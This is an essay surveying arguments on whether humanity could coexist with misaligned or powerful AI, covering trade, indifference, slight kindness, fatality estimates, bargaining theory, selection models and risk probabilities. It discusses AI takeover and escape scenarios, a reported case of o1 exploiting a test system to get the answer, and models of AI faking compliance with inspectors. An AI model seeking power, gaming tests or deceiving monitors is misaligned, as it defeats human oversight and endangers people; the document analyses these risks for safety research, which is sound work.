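People who doubt that AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues against the usual explanation for this, which is that ants are too weak and stupid to have anything we want. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops, or carry glue into cracks that we can't reach. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day, and that for $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, much less than a human cleaner would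 charge.

On her account, the reason we don't hire ants is that we can't talk to them. We can't tell them what we want or what we would offer in return, and they may lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. If we could tell them even that any colony that left the kitchen would get honey in the garden, both sides would gain. An AI could easily explain its terms to us, so this obstacle to trade wouldn't exist.

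Grace is right that being weak is different from being useless. But ants can do many things that we can't, and she concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. We could still offer the simplest deal, in which we get out of the AI's way and it spares us. That deal would save the AI at most the trouble of removing us, though, and it would work only while we had somewhere else to go.

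So trade would make peace likely only if AI stayed short of some resource that people don't use up, and people remained relatively good at work that saves it. There would also have to be no machine or engineered animal that could do that work with fewer resources than it takes to feed a person. And the work would have to support children, the sick and the old, or the AI might have reason to keep only a few million technicians. These conditions may well hold for a while, but it is hard to see why they would hold permanently.

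### Could AI simply ignore us?

A powerful AI might leave humans alone even if we had nothing to offer it, much as most ants survive because we have no use for the ground they live in. Cappelen and colleagues consider this hope, which they call "AI indifference". It would be enough for our survival that AI had no reason to destroy us, even if it were no moral saint. It might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave Earth to explore space.

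One of their four objections is that AI systems don't get their goals at random. Companies want AI workers that help them succeed, often against other companies, so training may produce systems that help some people at others' expense. This makes some conflict with humans likely, but it gives little reason to expect human extinction, since many human employees also want their company to beat its rivals and few would kill for it.

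The second is that even an indifferent AI may want our resources, or resist our attempts to control it. The third is that AI in general wouldn't stay indifferent. If a brilliant system flew off into space and left us in peace, its makers would go back to work on one they could use. Yudkowsky likewise argues in the MIRI essay that if OpenAI's system escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another.

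This third objection seems the strongest, because one harmless system is little evidence that the next will be harmless. If each new system independently had a 90% chance of being indifferent to us, the chance that the first ten were all indifferent would be only about 35%. The objection would be weaker if an early system stayed and prevented people from building dangerous successors, but that system would no longer be ignoring us.

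Finally, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that today's training methods can reliably produce even indifference. They single out the method in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones they liked. This method makes models easier to use, but doesn't ensure that their goals carry over to very different situations.

Some versions of the story avoid part of this. AI might take over the Earth and leave people in something like a wildlife refuge, or govern the world and otherwise let them flourish. It might tolerate people because they worship it. People might also escape to planets where machines break down. Cappelen and colleagues note that if humanity were too weak to threaten AI, AI would lose only the resources we used, and that it might not try to get the most out of every resource. But people in a refuge would probably be worse off than we are today,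 so they would survive without coexisting with AI in the full sense.

Yudkowsky doubts that a powerful AI would be so easily satisfied. He argues that even a lazy AI might build tireless machines to do its work, and that an AI with a hundred goals would want all of the Sun's energy if more energy always helped with even one of them. He also cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found an opening in the test system and started a new copy of the program that handed over the answer. Yudkowsky thinks training on hard problems produces this kind of persistence. That is plausible, but a persistent system wouldn't necessarily have unlimited ambition, since it might stop once its task was done.

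### Would a little kindness be enough?

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that a completely indifferent AI would not spare us, since it could take the energy in living things as well as the energy in the Sun. People keep cows because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful. They kept far fewer horses once they had cars, and many of the remaining horses are alive because somebody likes them. An AI that liked having us around would spare us too, but Soares thinks that making it care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasted as it grew more capable, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

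Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that Soares should put numbers on the argument. He guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing us. The main drawback of sparing us would be a delay, probably of about a month, while the AI expanded in a way that kept the Earth habitable. If the gain is that small, even a very weak wish to keep us alive would outweigh it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would care less about the civilisation that made it.

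He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. A weak AI might kill people to win. Several AI systems might fight each other, and then a few days' delay could decide which survived, though the delay would hardly matter to AI systems as a whole. An AI might also want something specific that was bad for us, such as turning the Earth into a data centre.

Soares answered that he had meant only to explain what an indifferent AI would do. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but expected it to build an improved imitation of us instead of looking after the people who already exist. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, adds that niceness isn't a single scale, so a system that acts nicely 95% of the time wouldn't necessarily set aside a decent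 share of the future for us.

An AI that is fond of humans could still change us in harmful ways, just as people who are fond of dogs have bred some with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. This is a better objection than the claim that AI will feel nothing at all. But an AI could also care about what humans want, and most people who care about their neighbours don't want to replace them with improved versions. Neither side has shown which kind of care is more likely to result from training.

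A commenter also responded to the worry that surviving humans might build a rival system, arguing that several AI guards for every person would add little to the cost of feeding that person. If so, an AI wouldn't need to wipe out humans to prevent a rival, but few people would choose to live under that much supervision.

Christiano's argument also depends on what it means to care "slightly". Suppose an AI could eventually reach a billion galaxies and would have to give up one of them to spare us. If it sets aside a fixed share of its resources for our welfare, as some people give a percentage of their income to charity, even a tiny share could be enough. But if it values our survival only as much as one star, however much it has, it wouldn't give up a galaxy for us, even though that is just a billionth of what it could reach.

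### What the estimates assume

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to express this disagreement as probabilities. All the figures below are for the case where misaligned AI has already taken over.

| Estimate | Chance of mass death |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | About 50% that billions of people die |
| Greenblatt, original estimate in the same discussion | 50% that more than 99% of people die |
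| Greenblatt, revised estimate there | 40% that more than half die, 20% that more than 99% die |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 25% that everyone dies, with about half of all people dying on average |

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) explains the last row. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that AI would have at least a small motive to keep us alive. It might care about us, or expect other powers, such as aliens it met later, to reward it for sparing us. He gives about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, or be racing other systems, or never get round to such a low priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough to stop industrial growth from killing most people.

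After allowing for other possibilities, including a stronger motive to protect us, he puts the chance that industrial growth causes extinction at about 15%. Most of the remaining danger comes from the takeover itself, since killing people might help the AI win or keep power. Even if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of people on average.

One reader broadly accepted this argument but gave no more than a 10–15% chance that AI would care even a little. He gave only a 1% chance that it would learn such a preference in training, because he thought this would require alignment to go very well, in which case AI probably wouldn't have taken over. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 12.5% and keep his 20%, the chance that a small motive saves us falls from about 70% to 10%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how likely AI is to care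 even a little, which nobody has measured.

Greenblatt's argument is a good reason to doubt that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, but even his figures don't imply that peaceful coexistence is likely. An AI with only a slight regard for people might boil the oceans and keep us in a shelter, which he expects would require a smaller sacrifice than preserving the Earth. Survivors would also have lost nearly all their power.

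For kindness to make coexistence likely, AI would have to care about existing people and what they want, including how they want to live. It would have to care enough to preserve a habitable Earth and leave them real freedom, even when that slowed it down. Its concern would also have to survive competition with less caring systems, or caring systems would have to be strong enough to restrain the others.

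## Would peace last as AI grows stronger?

Self-interest or a little kindness might keep a misaligned AI peaceful for now. But AI keeps getting more capable, and as it grows stronger it may stop favoring peace on the same terms. If people expect this, they may not want to make peace in the first place.

### How a shift of power wrecks a bargain

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows how such a shift can cause a war that leaves both sides worse off, even if each knows exactly how strong the other is. In his model, two states divide a stream of benefits, such as the income from a territory, each period. Either can start a war, which destroys part of the stream and gives the winner the rest permanently. Neither can commit to a future division.

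Suppose a war between humans and AI would destroy 20% of all resources. Humans would have a 50% chance of winning if they fought now, but only a 10% chance in any later period, because AI would have grown stronger. Fighting now would give humans an average of 50% × 80% = 40% of the original resources in every period.

Under the best peace that AI can offer, humans could keep everything in the first period but at most 28% after that, as in the earlier example of an AI with a 90% chance of winning. AI might promise humans half of everything forever, which both sides would prefer to a war now. But both sides know that this promise would be worthless once AI dominated. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same commitment problem with rising states.

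Let w be the share of the total weight that humans give to all the later periods together. Peace is then worth at most

(1 − w) × 100% + w × 28%,

and war is worth 40%. War is the better choice if w is more than five-sixths, or about 83%. People who cared that much about the future would fight now, and no promise that AI could credibly make would change their minds.

The result depends on how far humans' chance of winning falls from its initial 50%.

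| Humans' later chance of winning | Most they could keep later | Weight on the future above which they would fight now |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | They would never fight |
| 25% | 40% | They would never fight |
| 20% | 36% | 94% |
| 10% | 28% | 83% |
| 0% | 20% | 75% |

A fall of 25 percentage points or less is harmless here, because humans could still keep as much later as they could win by fighting now.

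How soon the shift comes also matters. If people discount the future by 3% a year, a shift less than about six years away leaves more than five-sixths of the total weight on the years after it. At 1% a year, the threshold is about 18 years. Spreading the fall over several small steps wouldn't help unless it also delayed the last step, since humans would still end up with 28%.

The example may make war look too attractive. It treats a 50% chance of losing everything as an ordinary gamble, but most people would give up a lot to avoid that risk to human survival. If that fear made the war worth only 25% to them, they would accept even the later 28%, and peace would last, though on poor terms.

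On the other hand, attacking AI while it is still weak might destroy few resources, since humans could shut it down. If a shutdown destroyed only 2% of resources, and people cared enough about the future, they would have reason to attack whenever they expected their chance of winning to fall by slightly more than 2 percentage points if they waited. So humans have the strongest reason to attack during the same period when it is easiest for them to be generous.

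Powell finds the same problem when striking first gives an advantage, because a side that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to attack. If war destroys 20% of what the sides are fighting over, and striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, no way of dividing it makes both sides willing to wait.

Better information can settle a disagreement about who would win, but it doesn't remove these problems. Powell's example is Britain before the Second World War. As British leaders became surer of what Hitler wanted, they became less willing to accommodate him.

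### Could humans and AI manage the shift?

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI's power to grow quickly. Models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. They sometimes gain new abilities suddenly. And AI can help build better AI, which could speed up progress further. He compares the danger to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

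These are good reasons to expect AI to become more capable, but the worked example depends on the chance of winning a war, and what humans do affects that chance too. Better AI could also strengthen human defences, if people could trust the systems they used.

Sometimes a deal itself shifts the balance of power between humans and AI. An AI might ask for permission to improve itself, or humans might ask it to accept an off-switch. Goldstein thinks such disputes are especially hard to settle, because even a limited right to self-improvement would give the AI some additional power.

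That may be too pessimistic. Powell describes a model by James Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If small concessions change the balance of power only slightly, the states never fight, even though each concession leads to another. The stronger state asks for a little at a time, always as much as its opponent will accept rather than fight. An AI could similarly gain small upgrades in return for something people wanted.

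This kind of peace would be little comfort, because the side that keeps giving way ends up no better off than if it had fought at the start. Peace can also break down if a single concession suddenly makes the other side much more powerful, as when a state gains a mountain pass. Powell finds that when war destroys 20% of the benefits, war is certain only if power jumps by at least 25 percentage points. An upgrade that unexpectedly gave an AI a dangerous new ability might cause such a jump.

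Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving AI. In the worked example, that would mean keeping humans' later chance of winning at 25% or more. The calculation shows why a limit could help, but not how to get competing companies and governments to follow one.

### What natural selection would favour

In Powell's model, states look ahead and choose what to do. Lo and Zhao ask what would happen without planning, if the AI systems that multiplied fastest became more common.

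Their model groups AI systems into lineages, such as a family of models that share a trained network and data centres. Each generation is a cycle of training and deployment lasting three months to a year. Aligned copies use some of their resources to provide a service to humans, such as public health work, while self-directed copies use everything to make more copies and so multiply faster in ordinary times.

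Butler hoped that machines would be kind because they needed people, but in this model, needing people isn't enough to make machines kind. If aligned systems make humanity richer and better at maintaining machines, every lineage benefits, including those that contributed nothing. Only the helpful lineage bears the burden of helping, which puts it at a disadvantage to its competitors.

Shared failures can give helpful AI systems an advantage. A software fault, a power cut or a coordinated shutdown may hit every copy in a lineage at once and leave them all needing repair. If people mostly repair systems that have helped them, being helpful makes a lineage more likely to recover. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run may then be a mixture of self-directed copies, which multiply when nothing goes wrong, and aligned copies, which people repair after a failure.

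When people offer repair but no other reward, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a) / (2s − 1).

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, and c is the fraction of its resources that a copy spends on helping. People repair an aligned copy with probability s, which is above one half, and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s. AI's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of humans' ability to repair it, is a. Selection favours zero alignment if the result is negative and full alignment if it is above 1.

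Suppose failures occur in 5% of generations and helping carries a 10% penalty. If people repair only aligned copies and AI can't repair itself, the favoured share is 50%. That share falls if people misjudge which systems to repair, or if AI relies less on people.

Humans also need a certain amount of alignment to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises the growth of the human population, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant. The required aligned share is

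(h − g/L) / (b + h),

where b is the benefit from a unit of aligned activity, h is the harm from a unit of self-directed activity, g is how fast humanity would grow without AI, and L is the greatest influence AI can reach. With L set at 1, suppose that b and h are both 5 percentage points of growth and g is 2%. The required share is then (5 − 2)/10 = 30%.

Selection favours the mixture that makes AI multiply fastest, but humans need one that keeps their own growth above zero. Nothing makes the share that selection favours match the share that humans need. The table combines the two examples.

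| Accuracy of human repair (s) | AI's self-repair, relative to human repair (a) | Aligned share that selection favours | Human growth at AI's greatest influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 45% | +1.5% |
| 100% | 20% | 31% | +0.1% |
| 90% | 5% | 32% | +0.2% |
| 90% | 20% | 14% | −1.6% |
| 100% | 60% | 0% | −3.0% |

In the fourth row, AI still does some useful work for people, but not enough to make up for the harm. If AI can also outgrow humanity without human help, the human population eventually shrinks to nothing.

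Several things could move the world to a lower row of this table. Lineages might develop ways to repair themselves, and once that works better for them than earning human help, selection no longer favors alignment at all. A growing AI population might have to share a limited supply of human repair. People might also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort from those who do it while everyone benefits.

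Other results are more hopeful. If AI can't repair itself at all, it can't drive humanity to extinction, because its own population would collapse as people became too few to repair it. People can also reward helpful systems in ordinary times. If they identify those systems with 90% accuracy, a reward worth 12.5% of a copy's normal output would make up for the 10% it loses by helping, and selection would favour full alignment even if AI could repair itself. But humans would have to keep providing rewards at that rate as the AI economy grew, perhaps far beyond their own.

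### A race that luck can decide

Lo and Zhao also simulated a version in which a larger human population can repair AI more effectively. At first humans multiply, which makes their help more valuable and pushes AI towards alignment. But AI multiplies too, so any harm it does matters more. The outcome depends on whether AI becomes aligned enough before its harm overwhelms human growth.

In one run, five shared failures during the first human generation held AI back. The aligned share passed the required 32% in the fourth generation, and the human population kept growing. In another run, with only one failure in the first generation, AI grew too quickly, the aligned share fell to zero, and the human population dwindled.

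Both runs used the same parameters and starting point. Lo and Zhao tried 1,000 random sequences of failures with these settings, and humans succeeded in 52% of them, meaning that the aligned share passed the required level within ten human generations. So knowing the rules and the starting point may not be enough to predict whether peace lasts. The 52% comes from one set of assumed numbers, so it is not an estimate of humanity's chances.

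To test how much the result depends on the parameter values, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of them from ranges chosen for illustration, with no self-repair and no rewards. The favoured share exceeded the required share in only 2.4% of combinations. Adding a reward worth 20% of normal output raised this to 36%, and choosing more favourable ranges for four parameters raised it to 99.7%. These are percentages of combinations, not probabilities of survival. They differ so much that the model can support almost any forecast until someone measures the parameters.

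A long peace may not be reassuring, because the share of AI systems that are aligned could fall too slowly for people to notice in their lifetimes. In some simulations, humans first restricted which AI systems could multiply and then lifted the restrictions. With 50 AI generations per human generation, the aligned share averaged at least 87% over the next human generation. In the long run it headed toward a level between 20% and 48%, depending on the parameters, and typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close.

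### How far to trust the model

The model assumes that self-directed AI harms people but doesn't explain why. If a system that ignored people did them no harm, h would be zero and humans would need no aligned AI to survive. The earlier arguments about land, energy and wages are therefore still needed to explain the harm.

Lo and Zhao also assume that copies in a lineage act independently. If the copies all act together, a lineage can't protect itself by mixing aligned and unaligned behaviour, and selection usually favours either full alignment or none. Their AI systems also don't plan. A real AI might foresee which behaviour people will reward, or try to influence those people.

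The treatment of humans is perhaps the least realistic part. In the model, the habit of checking AI systems spreads or disappears as people who have it leave more or fewer descendants. Real societies can pass a law and hire inspectors within a few years, and can repeal the law just as quickly, so the real outcome might be better or worse than the model's.

Lo and Zhao say that their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Their most useful finding, which doesn't depend on exact numbers, is that AI can need humans and still have no reason to help them unless people direct their support to the systems that help.

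### When AI has nothing to gain from peace

Salib and Goldstein concede that their case for peace through trade eventually fails, because "at the limit of AI power, no human-AI cooperation is possible." A sufficiently powerful AI would lose almost nothing by attacking and would run almost no risk of defeat. If it also had all the time, computing power and energy it could use, it would have no reason to trade.

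They think this limit is a long way off. To lose almost nothing by going to war, an AI would need cheap weapons that killed people but left the world's resources intact, and that worked too fast for people to destroy those resources out of spite. For trade to be worthless, the AI would have to do everything it wanted at once, so that hiring a human never freed it for something better. More power might also make peace easier. An AI that competed with people for energy might develop fusion and then be short of chips instead.

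Peace could fail before the losses from war and the gains from trade disappear. An AI would gain by attacking whenever the two added up to less than what it could take. Suppose humans own 15% of all resources, and the AI would lose 4% of all resources in a war and another 5% by losing trade with humans. If it took everything humans own, it would still gain 6%.

Humans could prevent that war by offering AI a better deal, but the terms would get worse for humans as AI grew stronger. If AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 5% of resources, it would insist on about 94% of them, leaving humans at most 6%. That could be plenty if the economy had grown twentyfold. If it hadn't, peace could continue long after coexistence in the full sense had ended.

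Salib and Goldstein also consider whether AI rights could end peace sooner, since an AI with property could buy computing power, weapons or influence. They argue that rights make little difference to weak systems, which humans can control anyway, or to extremely powerful ones, which would win a war anyway. For systems in between, they think rights would usually prevent a war and at worst postpone it.

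But postponing a war can harm humans if AI grows stronger in the meantime. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that humans might have had some chance of defeating the weaker system and none against the later one, as in the worked case. A government that expected AI rights to delay a war until humans could no longer win would have reason to refuse those rights, or to attack while it still had a chance.

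### Duties for AI systems

They propose attaching duties to the rights. AI systems would not be allowed to improve themselves without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. The law might also stop them from getting better at certain jobs that people still do best, so that they would still need human workers. AI systems would also have to keep records of how they used their computing power, cooperate with monitors and share copies of their trained networks.

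Salib and Goldstein think rights make such rules enforceable. An AI with money and contracts can be fined or lose its licence to trade, unlike one that expects to be deleted anyway. A small step towards dangerous power may do no immediate harm, so they would base the penalty on how much the step helped the AI escape control, and such penalties would often look severe.

Lo and Zhao's model suggests that severe penalties can favor AI systems that fake compliance. In one of their examples, real compliance reduces a lineage's growth by 10% and faking it reduces growth by 15%. Inspectors misjudge 10% of the compliant systems but never catch the fakes. If the penalty cuts a system's growth by 10%, self-directed systems do best. At 30%, compliant systems do best. At 90%, fakes do best, because compliant systems suffer so much from the inspectors' mistakes. Harsh penalties may therefore work only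 if inspectors are hard to fool.

A rule against self-improvement also leaves a large gap, because an AI company can train a stronger successor even if its current system obeys every rule. So duties on AI would have to come with limits on the companies that make it. The duties also have to work before an AI becomes powerful enough to ignore the courts, because it could then ignore the fines too.

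Salib and Goldstein would also try to keep humans strong by investing in defence and in skills that complement what AI does well. That could slow the shift of power, but it might be expensive. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If people had to spend a large part of their income every year on guarding against AI, they might also consider removing the threat for good.

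### Losing out without a war

Even if all this prevented a war, people could still be much worse off. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe by slowly losing influence over the systems that run society. They think present trends and incentives could cause this without any hostile AI or any single great advance in AI capabilities.

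One possible threat to peace is economic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how employers might adopt capable AI so widely that people lose their jobs and eventually can't afford basic necessities. Governments, too, have usually needed people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, which gives even selfish rulers some reason to keep them healthy and fairly content. A government that got all this from machines would have less reason to listen to them.

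People might also give up their independence because AI is reliable. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao model humans who can either rely on AI or keep the ability to manage without it. Staying independent puts people at a disadvantage and helps only when AI fails, so selection favours a level of independence equal to the chance of a serious failure divided by the size of the disadvantage. If failures strike in 12% of human generations and the disadvantage is 30%, the favoured level is 40%. If better engineering cuts failures to 3%, it drops to 10%. In one of their examples, people need a level above 40% to keep AI systems under control. Safer technology could then leave people less able to control it, without anyone deciding to give up control.

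*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI progress continues without interruption. The objection is fair, because if millions of people lost their incomes, the resulting unrest or fall in spending might cut off the investment that AI depends on. But an interruption wouldn't necessarily restore people's influence, since existing systems could already be doing much of the work that once gave people bargaining power.

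People might notice and vote for a change, and Kulveit and colleagues don't regard the outcome as inevitable. They call for limits on how fast AI's influence grows, ways to strengthen human influence, and international coordination. But people need influence to pass such measures, so they would have to act before they lost it, while life still seemed to be improving.

Sharing out the profits from AI would deal with poverty, but not with humans' loss of influence. Salib and Goldstein's proposed ban on AI buying political influence would address part of that loss, but it would not affect officials who follow an AI's advice because it is usually better than their own judgment.

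## How can stories about the future be turned into probabilities?

The arguments for lasting peace hold only under some conditions. Estimating how likely peace is means assigning probabilities to those conditions and combining them. People who have tried this put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from about 3% to about 77%. Some of that gap reflects disagreement about AI, but some may come from how they divide up the question.

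### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start with survival stories and find four main ones:

1. Scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau).
2. Humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
3. AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying us (alignment).
4. Some extremely powerful systems do have the goal of destroying us, but people can reliably detect and disable them (oversight).

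AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. Destruction includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy. Each story has to hold for a few thousand years, which makes it harder to believe. A technical plateau would have to outlast centuries of research, and AI is improving fast. A ban would have to hold even though any country or company could gain by breaking it. Disasters have turned people against technologies before, as the Hindenburg fire did with airships, but no such reaction has yet lasted a thousand years. Oversight relies on people and off-switches that sometimes fail. A risk of 0.1% a year would add up to a 63% chance of destruction over 1,000 years.

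Cappelen and colleagues don't settle on one set of chances. They work out what several imaginary people should conclude.

| View | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance that AI destroys humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Fan of a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
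| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each story nine times the chance that the pessimist does, and gets a chance of destruction 6,561 times lower. Someone who gave each story a chance between 5% and 25% would get a chance of destruction between 32% and 81%.

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. Suppose you are 80% sure that a plateau or a ban will save us. To keep the total risk to 5% or less, you must be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work if extremely powerful AI arrives anyway. That figure isn't unreasonably high, since you would reach it by giving alignment an even chance, and oversight an even chance if alignment failed. So the argument makes a risk of about 5% hard to rule out, but gives an optimist little reason to go much higher.

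The first two stories also don't involve coexistence with extremely powerful AI, because it never exists in them. The moderate optimist gives humanity about a 94% chance of surviving, but 75 of those percentage points come from a plateau or a ban. If extremely powerful AI arrives, she gives survival a 75% chance. The chance of coexistence in the full sense is lower, since Cappelen and colleagues count outcomes in which humanity merely loses political control as survival.

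### Why each chance depends on the earlier failures

Every percentage in that table after the first is conditional. The figure for a ban is the chance that a ban succeeds if there is no technical plateau, and the figure for oversight is the chance that oversight works if everything else has failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing four biased coins in turn, where each toss happens only if the previous one came up tails.

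These conditional chances are easy to get wrong. Suppose we think we are equally likely to live in a forgiving world, where each safeguard has an 80% chance of working, or an unforgiving one, where each has a 20% chance. Each safeguard, considered alone, then has a 50% chance of working. Multiplying four 50% chances of failure would wrongly give a 6.25% chance that all four fail.

But if the first safeguard fails, we are probably in the unforgiving world, and the second has only a 32% chance of working. If the first three fail, the fourth has about a 21% chance of working. The probability that all four fail is therefore about 20.6%, more than three times the first answer.

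There are reasons to expect real failures to be correlated. If governments can't cooperate on a ban, they may not cooperate on oversight either. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a conflict of interest between humans and AI would make AI harder to align and to control.

One safeguard can also weaken another. In one of Cappelen and colleagues' scenarios, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They recommend preparing to turn any accident or near miss into support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

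### Six steps to disaster

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had earlier worked backward from a catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he lists what would have to happen for AI to cause one by 2070. He considers systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy.

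| Premise | Chance, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power against people's wishes than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
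| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith asks readers to treat the numbers as very rough. His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first premise now looks much more likely than 65%. If we treat the first two as certain and keep his other figures, the total rises to about 10%.

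Carlsmith estimates the probability of doom by multiplying the probabilities of six premises that must all be true for doom to happen. Cappelen and colleagues also multiply, but they start from four routes to survival and use the probability that each one fails.

### Does dividing a story into steps make it look unlikely?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method produces numbers that are much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he points out that people like to sound reasonably uncertain about each step, which pulls every answer towards 50%. An outcome that needs *n* such steps then gets a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these two figures.

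Soares's own figures for a three-step version of the argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he tried the six-step version, he got 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he was making the same mistake himself.

He also shows how to get the opposite result. Suppose humanity needs three things to survive until 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. Someone who assigns these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at 22.5%. So someone moderately unsure about everything might put doom at 5% or at 77.5%, depending on which outcome they divided into steps.

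Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. According to Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, Yudkowsky divides it into three parts. People don't change their minds enough as they imagine each step coming true, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. In the standard example, the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages in 2015 and estimated his chance at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his odds in the fourth should be much better.

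Carlsmith anticipated this problem. His report includes a version with only three premises, which also comes to about 5%, but this is a weak check because he chose the numbers to be consistent with the longer version. He also says that 5% is a lower bound, since AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false. He told Soares that he doubted such cases made up more than half of the danger. The charge has some force against him, but it can't explain the whole gap between 5% and 77%, because Soares also thinks that alignment is much harder than Carlsmith does and that society will respond much worse.

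The charge applies to the survival stories too, since listing more of them lowers the estimate of doom. If Cappelen and colleagues had listed six stories instead of four, and given each an even chance, their moderate optimist would have put doom at 1.6% instead of 6.25%. But they are arguing that the danger is significant, so a method that tends to understate it makes their conclusion more secure.

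Somebody who uses survival stories to argue that the danger is small has more to worry about. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gave these chances of escape:

- 10% that nobody ever builds artificial superintelligent agents
- 70% that ordinary training aligns them
- 70% that better methods do so if ordinary training doesn't
- 60% that a near miss leads people to shut the dangerous systems down
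- 20% that AI couldn't defeat humanity even if it tried

That leaves a 2.6% chance of disaster, which he considers terrifyingly high. He says he allowed for the earlier failures at each stage, but Harms doubts he allowed for them enough. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than he thought, and his third figure should perhaps be much lower than his second. Cutting the third and fourth figures to 40% each would triple the risk to 7.8%.

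The same mistake can make doom look too likely. Harms gives the example of someone who divides the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each one. The total risk comes to 63%, even though nobody has learned anything new about any of those years. The case against oversight has a similar problem, because it depends on small risks adding up over thousands of years. If oversight had worked for 500 years, people would have good reason to think it more reliable than they had feared. Cappelen and colleagues can answer that AI would keep getting stronger, so oversight that had worked on older systems might not work on a new one.

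Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims do require many things to go right. You are very unlikely to be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after winning the lottery, and multiplying those chances is not a fallacy. Whether multiplying is appropriate depends on whether the outcome needs every step. Carlsmith doubted that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions, and any chance of surviving without meeting all three would have to be added to the 22.5%.

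He also suggested looking for a common cause behind several steps, such as how suddenly AI becomes powerful, and making it a separate premise. The forgiving and unforgiving worlds are a simple example.

Another complaint, made in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, is that Carlsmith asks whether we avoid a catastrophe instead of whether we reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. The difference matters for peace because people still alive in 2070 might be no safer than they were in 2030.

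### A superintelligence could have any goal

Pessimists sometimes start from a mere possibility too. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on which final goals it could have. The usual example is a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the whole Earth, including its people, into them.

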